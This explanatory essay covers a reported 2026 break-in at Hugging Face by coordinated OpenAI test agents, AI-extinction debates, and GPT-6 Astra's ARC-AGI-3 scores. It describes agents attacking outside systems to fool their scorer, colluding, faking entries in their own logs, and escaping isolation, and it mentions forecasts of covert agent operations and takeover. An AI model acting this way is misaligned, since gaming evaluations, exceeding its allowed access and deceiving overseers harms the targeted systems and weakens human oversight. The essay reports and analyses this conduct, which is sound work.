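OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their makers, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They sent more than 70,000 messages and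 files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way. The test's designers estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks. The agents soon found a shortcut to the answers, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would examine their working and fail them for cheating. They looked for information about the scorer so that they could fool it, and some thought Hugging Face might have it. ("Concluded" and "thought" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which the investigators could read.)

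They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI wasn't checking how they reached their answers, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
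| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Login details or computer systems to share | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 per cent by solutions or earlier attempts. Hugging Face had said the intruders wanted the answers to a security test, an explanation that had some basis but was incomplete. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that she also believed this explanation when she began the investigation (Cotra, 2026).

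These figures are rough. The investigators didn't have time to check the sorting carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the sorting, was one of the two models that took part in the attack. They said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it set the dates they could study and could remove confidential information, and the agreed questions didn't include how good its safeguards were. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

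### "Rogue", "swarm" and "escaped"

Deccan Chronicle blamed "Rogue AI Agents" in its headline for *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a Reuters story. Axios illustrated *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) with a swarm of shapes passing under a magnifying glass. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* described "a swarm of agents" and said that Claude "broke out" of a supposedly sealed test at Anthropic. Fortune used "escaped" in a September headline about a later incident at OpenAI.

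"Rogue" usually describes someone who has turned against his own side. The agents did break the rules. Their instructions allowed only one method, and Wijk and colleagues found that they recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active at the time joined anyway, though at least one called it malicious and stayed out. But they were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, much as the boat in Clark's racing game was trying to score points. A reader of Cotra's essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description for a system that might just be trying very hard to complete its task.

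That explanation also doesn't account for why some agents, without being instructed to, gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in certain situations. That may be the reason, but the investigators could not look into it.

The word "swarm" accurately conveys that the agents were numerous and coordinated. But it also suggests insects acting on instinct, whereas these agents assigned tasks, argued and bargained. One proposed a risky experiment for everyone's benefit, then withdrew after working out that it might fail its own task.

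"Escaped" suggests a prisoner who wants to be free, and none of the reasons in the table resembles that. The agents behaved more like a student who leaves an exam to break into the examiner's office and look for the marking scheme.

All three words draw attention away from OpenAI. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complained that reporters had treated the model like "some silicon serial killer". He cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI's engineers had switched off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She did not think the AI was out of control, because its operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention.

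Mitchell is right about who was responsible, but the timetable makes her last point less comforting, because an off switch gives control only to someone who knows there is a reason to use it. On 5 July OpenAI began a security investigation after its agents overloaded an internal system. It paused some tests, then approved a restart on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face peaked on 11 July. Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

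The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained faked entries, all of them small and obvious tests as far as the investigators could tell. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Cotra worries because people would read the same records.

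The press was therefore misleading about the agents' motives but more accurate about control. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described growing concern in Washington about AI programs "eluding human control", a plainer and better phrase because it doesn't require the reader to guess what the programs wanted.

### Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first stage of training language models. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as saying that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes,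 and that those at Anthropic had but felt they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on making AI pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said that the risk from present models was low, but that he feared superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which might emerge if AI systems began improving themselves.

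Coxon made the same distinction on CNN. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he said, because current models were not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree, as International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports. He called incidents such as the Hugging Face attack "warning shots" and suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. His qualification about current risk was easy to miss, and the original post, which referred to the end of the decade, drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

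Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and was two months short of receiving his company shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. This is fairly good evidence that he meant what he said, though NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* adds that he still held shares in OpenAI. Those shares could rise if frightening people about AI really does sell it, or fall if it leads to a ban.

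He was a weaker witness on Anthropic's conduct than his first posts suggested. He had written that neither company was acting responsibly, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that the pressure to win would eventually make people cut corners, a prediction that someone with no inside knowledge could also make.

### Amodei's proposal and the politicians

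Dario Amodei had argued for years that Anthropic could build AI carefully and still compete. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He said that proposals to pause in 2023 had made "little sense", because the models then were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the risk.

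Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in, in which he thought the agents had acted as "a fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

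"Fanatically devoted" is too strong. Helping other agents was a reason for only 21 of the 100 agents in the table, and several of those that sacrificed themselves believed the scorer would fail them anyway. The forecast of damage also goes beyond what anyone had found. It assumes that more capable agents with the same faults would do far worse, but the investigation did not address whether even these agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

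The essay proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public.

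President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. By the same account, President Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", and China's Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In his answer, Trump did not dispute that the agents had broken into Hugging Face or that stronger ones might be dangerous, but he treated losing to China as the greater danger. This was not capability denial, because someone who thought AI was useless would not worry so much about losing the race for it.

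Trump did accept some milder measures. At the end of September the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the American left, told the BBC's Newsnight that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves gave such warnings.

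In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, so from January 2027 they will have the power to demand documents and testimony. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists what members say they intend to investigate. After two months of talk about extinction, these politicians were evidently still interested in more ordinary subjects. The newest entries on 1 December concerned Google's treatment of schools that turn off its AI, Nvidia chips that ended up in China, and surveillance by government contractors.

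### What a 10 per cent chance of extinction means

When Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's figure, he called it "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball, who recounts the exchange in the Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, had already complained that the number seemed "plucked out of thin air". Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and thinks adding a percentage only makes guesswork look like mathematics.

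A weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain can compare her forecasts with what happened on hundreds of days. Hubinger has no past cases of superintelligence to compare his figure with. His figure is a statement of how strongly he expects the outcome, not a measurement, though his experience may make it worth knowing.

Putting the chance of extinction at "more than 10 per cent" is still more informative than calling it "a real possibility", which one listener may take to mean 1 per cent and another 40. A figure also lets people ask whether someone's behaviour fits his beliefs. But this one sets only a lower limit, so a person who thought the chance was 90 per cent could say the same.

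The period matters as well. Suppose the risk were the same every year and came to 10 per cent over ten years. The yearly risk r would satisfy

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9

which makes r about 1.05 per cent. Over four years, the total would be about 4.1 per cent. Hubinger doesn't expect a constant risk, since he thinks present models pose little danger. But "within the next decade" and "by the end of the decade" are different claims, and a reader who saw his reply below Coxon's post could easily merge them.

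Waiting to see what happens will hardly settle whether the figure was right. Imagine two forecasters whom you trust equally, one of whom puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent. If humanity survives the decade, the first had given that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the second 99.9 per cent. Your confidence in the first should then be

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47 per cent

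compared with 50 per cent at the start. If humanity doesn't survive, there will be nobody to give the first forecaster credit.

More modest forecasts are easier to test. Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027, the leading AI agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation of their own inside an AI company. Amodei's prediction about hijacked computers runs until September 2027. Both are about what agents could do, so a controlled experiment might confirm them even if no agent had done it outside the lab.

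A single figure also conceals what the speaker assumes people will do. Let s be the chance that companies slow down, a the risk if they do, and b the risk if they race. The overall risk is

s × a + (1 − s) × b

With s at 50 per cent, a at 2 per cent and b at 18 per cent, the answer is 10 per cent. It is also 10 per cent if a and b are both 10 per cent. Slowing down would prevent most of the danger in the first case and none of it in the second. A politician who hears only the 10 per cent figure can't tell whether a slowdown is worthwhile.

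In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build it. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a sensible objection to a bare percentage, but his claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is also a forecast, and he offers no figure that anyone could check.

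Some percentages describe progress rather than probability. Cotra wrote that, compared with earlier cases of AI agents cheating, the break-in felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing how far agents had come, in scale, cooperation and deceit, towards behaviour that could end in a takeover, not the chance that one would happen. She added an explanation after one reader took her to expect a takeover within six months.

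Kantrowitz doesn't use "unquantifiable" to mean "negligible", though it is easy to read the word that way. He says it would be unwise to discount the fears completely, and anyone who accepts Price's principle that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities would agree. But if nobody can put a number on the risk, nobody can know that 10 per cent is too high, so Kantrowitz is more confident than his argument permits when he calls such predictions "science fiction".

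### A story imposed by the industry, or only marketing

In The New World, Ball wrote that Coxon and Hubinger had both acted in good faith, and that many people who make such claims seem to believe what they say. But he objects to the authority that journalists give them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had anything else, since anybody who read the news could have told the same story.

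In Prospect, Ball argues that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. He says technology companies have promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand, and have repeated it so successfully that they now believe it themselves. Warnings about AI flatter the companies by implying that it is dangerous because geniuses made it. He also objects to treating technical progress as a law of nature, which leaves the public with nothing to decide.

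Ball's criticism of the interviews is fair, and he applies the same standard to optimists. He notes that drug developers are dismayed when Demis Hassabis predicts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. But his history of the warnings doesn't fit the claim that the industry imposed them. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who run a research institute that wants companies to stop building such systems. The industry made the story famous and may profit from it, but it took much of it from outsiders like these, who weren't selling chatbots.

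Kantrowitz complains that only two opinions were getting through to the public: that AI has a good chance of killing us all, and that saying so is just marketing. He thinks both are wrong. The first treats speculation as knowledge, and the second ignores the evidence that many people in Silicon Valley are sincerely afraid. The second also overlooks how their warnings could hurt AI companies. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," he writes. AI was already unpopular in the United States, and politicians were using the warnings to call for hearings and pauses while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

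The cost alone doesn't prove that nobody meant the warnings to sell anything, because advertisements can fail. Kantrowitz's argument works better for employees like Coxon, who don't plan their companies' publicity. He thinks speaking out is good marketing for them personally, since it can lead to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but he adds that this doesn't make the warnings wrong.

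### What the alarm cost the companies

OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In late September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

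On 9 September the Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October, and said it was reckless to continue testing after the company had detected the agents' behaviour, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Democrats also sent questions. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly tested risky models in an unsafe environment and misled the public about its safety measures. The state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, of which it had disclosed 27. No court had ruled on these claims by early December.

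OpenAI did not choose to be investigated or sued, so those consequences can't show that it was sincere, but they make it very hard to believe that the company welcomed the break-in as publicity. If the figure of 80 incidents is correct, OpenAI kept most of its frightening stories private, the opposite of what the theory that fear sells would predict.

The pauses and the shelved model are better evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI could have carried on. A company that thought the danger imaginary would have been losing money for nothing. Its lawyers may instead have feared a second break-in, but they would have had to think one was likely. Either way, the evidence concerns agents that ignore their limits, and we can learn little from it about whether anyone at OpenAI expects extinction.

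These costs don't refute Ball's argument about prestige, because someone can lose money and still enjoy being treated as one of the few people who understand the most dangerous invention in history. Nor do they dispel the suspicion that the largest companies want rules that suit them. Quartz had already described an essay Amodei published in January as "a positioning statement". In his September essay, he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give the leading developers time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that applied to everyone would keep those developers in the lead.

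But Amodei was already asking for mandatory testing in June, a month before the break-in, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. Either a long-held worry or a long-held commercial plan could explain that, so the details of the rules he wanted are more revealing. In November he asked Congress for independent audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also said that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued for harm. A company that mainly wanted comfortable rules would have asked for the opposite on both points.

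He still rejects a complete halt, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", and it is easier to propose a law than to comply with one. Anthropic could, however, carry out its promise to admit evaluators immediately. In early December the blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the access that Anthropic and OpenAI had given evaluators, but said that neither was giving them the full access of an employee. He wrote that the companies had intellectual property to protect.

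## GPT-6 Astra and the claim of human-level intelligence

On 3 September 2026, less than two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, or human-level AI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The best-known evidence was a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games. On the same day, the makers of the games published another score for the model, 62.7 per cent, and said they were not calling it AGI.

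### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each of its 135 games is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go", so general knowledge is little help.

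In one game, the player has to turn a container and pour paint from it to copy a picture in the corner. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 identified the key that turned the container by its fourth move and the key that poured the paint by its sixth, but never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* also describes GPT-5.5 mistaking a different game for the arcade classic Breakout.

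ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but a typical person would not solve every one. It tried 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, and considered a game for the test only if at least two of the ten people who attempted it finished every level at first sight. People can solve all the games partly because ARC Prize left out the ones they couldn't. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that humans reliably score above 90 per cent, but the rule for choosing games doesn't support that. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. Unlike the 100 per cent figure, this is an estimate of average performance, though OpenAI had an interest in a low number.

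The scoring rewards players who learn quickly. Only moves in the game count, however long a model thinks between them. Let h be roughly the median number of moves among people who finished a level, and a the number the AI took. The AI's score for that level is

(h ÷ a)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. Taking twice as many moves as a person gives 25 per cent, and taking ten times as many gives 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores nothing, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that matches the human figure on four levels and never finishes the last gets

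(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15 ≈ 67 per cent

A score of 63 per cent could therefore come from playing well but stopping before the hardest level, or from finishing every level with about 26 per cent more moves than the human figure.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent.

### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. A language model can't press a key by itself, so the harness shows it the grid, passes its move to the game and controls how much of the earlier play it sees next time.

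ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface. With it, Astra could keep any notes it wrote, but not the private reasoning behind them. The other harness used OpenAI's own context management, which kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised older material when the record grew too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

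| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better with a good memory and no extra reasoning effort than with maximum effort and a poor memory. The best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

OpenAI had described the problem in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent. The standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, and also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

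The people in ARC Prize's tests remembered their earlier thinking, so 99.9 per cent is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people. In a run with OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer moves than the human figure on 96 per cent of levels. The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because each company would otherwise use settings that suit its own model. Even this score is above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, although ARC Prize scored Astra on private games, which are harder than the public ones.

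Using the second harness wasn't cheating, because OpenAI's settings were of a kind Chollet had already said was acceptable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the test but accepted general settings available to every customer. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far. The same two settings had taken Sol to only 38.3 per cent, even though its games were easier, so most of Astra's success must have come from the model.

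It is harder to tell whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised this possibility in July about Claude Opus 5, which had jumped to 30.2 per cent. Anthropic had developed that model after the format became public. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, and it did worse when one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same type, though his test couldn't show how Anthropic had trained the model. Astra also came out after the format was public. OpenAI says its harness settings don't target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement doesn't cover Astra's training.

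### The launch and the headlines

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. Astra had reached that point when run with OpenAI's context management, and the announcement disclosed this harness in a footnote.

The table in the announcement was misleading, however. It put Astra's 99.9 per cent, achieved on a different harness, next to standard-harness scores of 7.8 per cent for Sol and 30.2 per cent for Opus 5. OpenAI's own July article had shown how much the harness mattered. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous increase over Sol. The table's comparison was hype because the gain it showed came partly from better settings, not just the new model. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had repeated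 the comparison without that caveat.

Other figures in the announcement changed after publication. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies and found five altered results. Astra's rate of false statements on one internal test went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy used the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was more forgiving, because scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, but he wanted companies to say what they had changed. Doing so would take little effort and would help outsiders tell a correction from a change made to help sales.

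ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but declined to call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more open-ended. Knoop said there was not yet enough evidence. Gary Marcus also disputed that Astra was AGI, according to Expansión, which ran the headline "AGI has arrived" on 7 September.

Journalists had both scores from the first day. Buntz (2026) put both in a same-day headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The Japanese site ASCII announced in its headline that AI had surpassed humans at tackling the unknown (*OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*), but its article reported the lower score and said that nobody could yet claim AGI. Four days after the launch, Infobae's *El récord de GPT-6 Astra en ARC-AGI-3 dependió de un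 ajuste clave* (2026) focused on the harness. People who read only the headlines could have formed quite different ideas of what Astra had done, depending on which ones they saw.

### Whether Astra counts as AGI

AGI has several definitions, and Astra satisfies some of them much better than others.

The least demanding definition of general intelligence, from ARC Prize's paper, is the ability to deal with problems that a system was not specifically designed or trained for. Astra meets this definition fairly well, if OpenAI didn't train it on similar games. It learned the rules of dozens of games it had never seen and wrote compact notes, in what was almost its own algebraic notation, to keep track of them.

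ARC Prize sets a higher standard for AGI itself, which must be able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Failing to learn one thing that people learn easily would therefore rule a system out, while succeeding at one task would not be enough to qualify it. ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI follows from this definition and is not a judgment of how well Astra played.

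OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The evidence suggests that Astra does not meet this definition. Days after the launch, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that over half of the 4–8 hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention, a figure that excludes failed tasks. A system that usually needs help during a day's work is hard to describe as highly autonomous, even though human employees ask for help too.

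The Forecasting Research Institute uses an even stricter definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that beat 90% of lawyers, accountants and programmers but only half of therapists would not qualify. No human has ever met this standard either, so "human-level" is an odd name for it. In the institute's June 2026 survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Brockman's belief that AGI had arrived in 2026 contradicts that forecast less directly than it seems to, because he was using a different test.

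Under the ordinary description, AI that matches people across most mental tasks, the answer depends on the tasks. OpenAI's announcement reports these scores for Astra:

| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very difficult mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 40.9% |

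The table contains no human scores, so it does not show whether Astra does better or worse than people. Someone who looked only at the mathematics results would call Astra superhuman, and someone who looked only at the data science results might think it not good enough to hire. But the tests are not equally hard, and a good professional might also get 41 per cent on AutomationBench. The low scores show only that Astra often fails at such work.

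Comparisons with other models are more reliable. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Astra scored 57.2 per cent with tools, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 per cent. The Next Web reports that Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as Sol and found it worse at banking support and some scientific programming. A general leap in intelligence would probably have raised the overall score, although the score covers only some of what the model can do.

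How dangerous Astra is depends little on how AGI is defined. OpenAI made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests because the model had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A system could cross that threshold even if it were too bad at data science to be called AGI.

### Moving the goalposts

ARC-AGI-3 is the third test in a series. The first two were sets of puzzles with coloured grids. Each test looked very hard for AI when it appeared, and AI systems have since solved or nearly solved each one.

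| Test | Released | Early result | High score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% in a 2020 competition | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% at launch | 100% with OpenAI's context management |

The o3 figure comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and ARC Prize's *Results* lists the latest scores. Anyone who has watched this happen three times may suspect ARC Prize of moving the goalposts, or of the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

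ARC Prize has some defence against this, because it released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, when the best models were still failing ARC-AGI-2. So it hadn't invented the new test to avoid admitting that models had beaten the old one. It also had a technical reason for replacing the grid puzzles. While checking Google's Gemini 3, it noticed that the model's reasoning referred to colours by the numbers ARC puzzles use, though nobody had given it that code. The model had apparently seen a great deal of ARC material in training, and a high score on a familiar kind of puzzle is weaker evidence that a system can handle something new.

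Test makers can replace a solved test and still credit the result, just as a school can give a pupil a harder exam without denying that she passed the first one. ARC Prize (2025) said the 2024 results on ARC-AGI-1 marked the arrival of AI systems that reason. After Astra's success, ARC Prize also admitted that it had been wrong to expect, before launching ARC-AGI-3, that machines might solve the games but would need far more moves than people.

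ARC Prize had even made its human baseline easier to match. At launch it compared models with the second-best of ten human players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the best model scored 0.37 per cent. By April it was using the median of those who finished, and three of the four models it had first reported on scored higher.

Still, critics have a reasonable complaint about how ARC Prize designs its tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers look for tasks that people can do and machines can't, people will naturally start far ahead on each new test. The gap between 100 per cent and 0.50 per cent in March 2026 usefully showed that such tasks existed, but it didn't measure how far AI was from people in general. Quoting it that way was the same kind of mistake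 as quoting 99.9 per cent as proof of AGI.

ARC Prize has also never said what result would be enough to show AGI. Its definition requires "any skill", so it can always ask for one more test. This is logically sound, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know when the argument will end. ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so enthusiasts who treated Astra's score as proof also shifted the standard, by changing what the test was for after seeing the result.

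A sceptic could accept that Astra played these games very well and still doubt that it was AGI. But one who cited the games in March as evidence against AI, and now says that learning an unfamiliar game never had anything to do with intelligence, would need to explain why he cited them.

### After September

The gap between the two harnesses persisted. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored 100 per cent with its own context management and 70.3 per cent on the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent, so which company can claim first place now depends on the harness. The test is nearly saturated when companies use their own settings, but on the standard harness the best model still loses nearly a fifth of the marks.

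OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promoted the new model's lower costs and its use for slides, spreadsheets and legal work. These uses are closer to the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter than puzzle games are, and customers can check the claims themselves.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first three months of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

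## News coverage and public opinion in numbers

Hope and worry about AI have mostly grown together, though their shares have changed. The evidence comes from studies that sorted news articles and from polls that repeatedly asked Americans how they feel. People often describe the history of AI as a pendulum, in which excitement gives way to fear or disappointment and later returns, but in that case hopeful news stories would have become rarer as worried ones became more common.

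### Thirty years of one newspaper

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) studied more than three million New York Times articles published from 1986 to 2016. They selected over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated each paragraph's optimism about AI on a five-point scale, then marked any specific hopes and concerns it expressed, such as better healthcare or humans losing control.

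Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period, and both kinds became much more common after 2009. The share of AI articles that expressed concern about loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, while complaints that the field was making too little progress became less common. Hopes for AI in healthcare also grew.

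These results are now old, and the method was rough. The workers agreed only 70 per cent of the time on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern if just one of the three workers had ticked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out were not about that topic. Requiring two votes would have removed the mistakes but lost 41 per cent of the genuine cases. Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years, so a jump from one year to the next means little, although a tripling over decades is harder to dismiss.

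### The year before ChatGPT

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles published from July 2021 to June 2022 in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Three trained graduate students coded the articles on 40 points, including whether benefits or costs were more prominent and whether the language was extravagant or disappointed.

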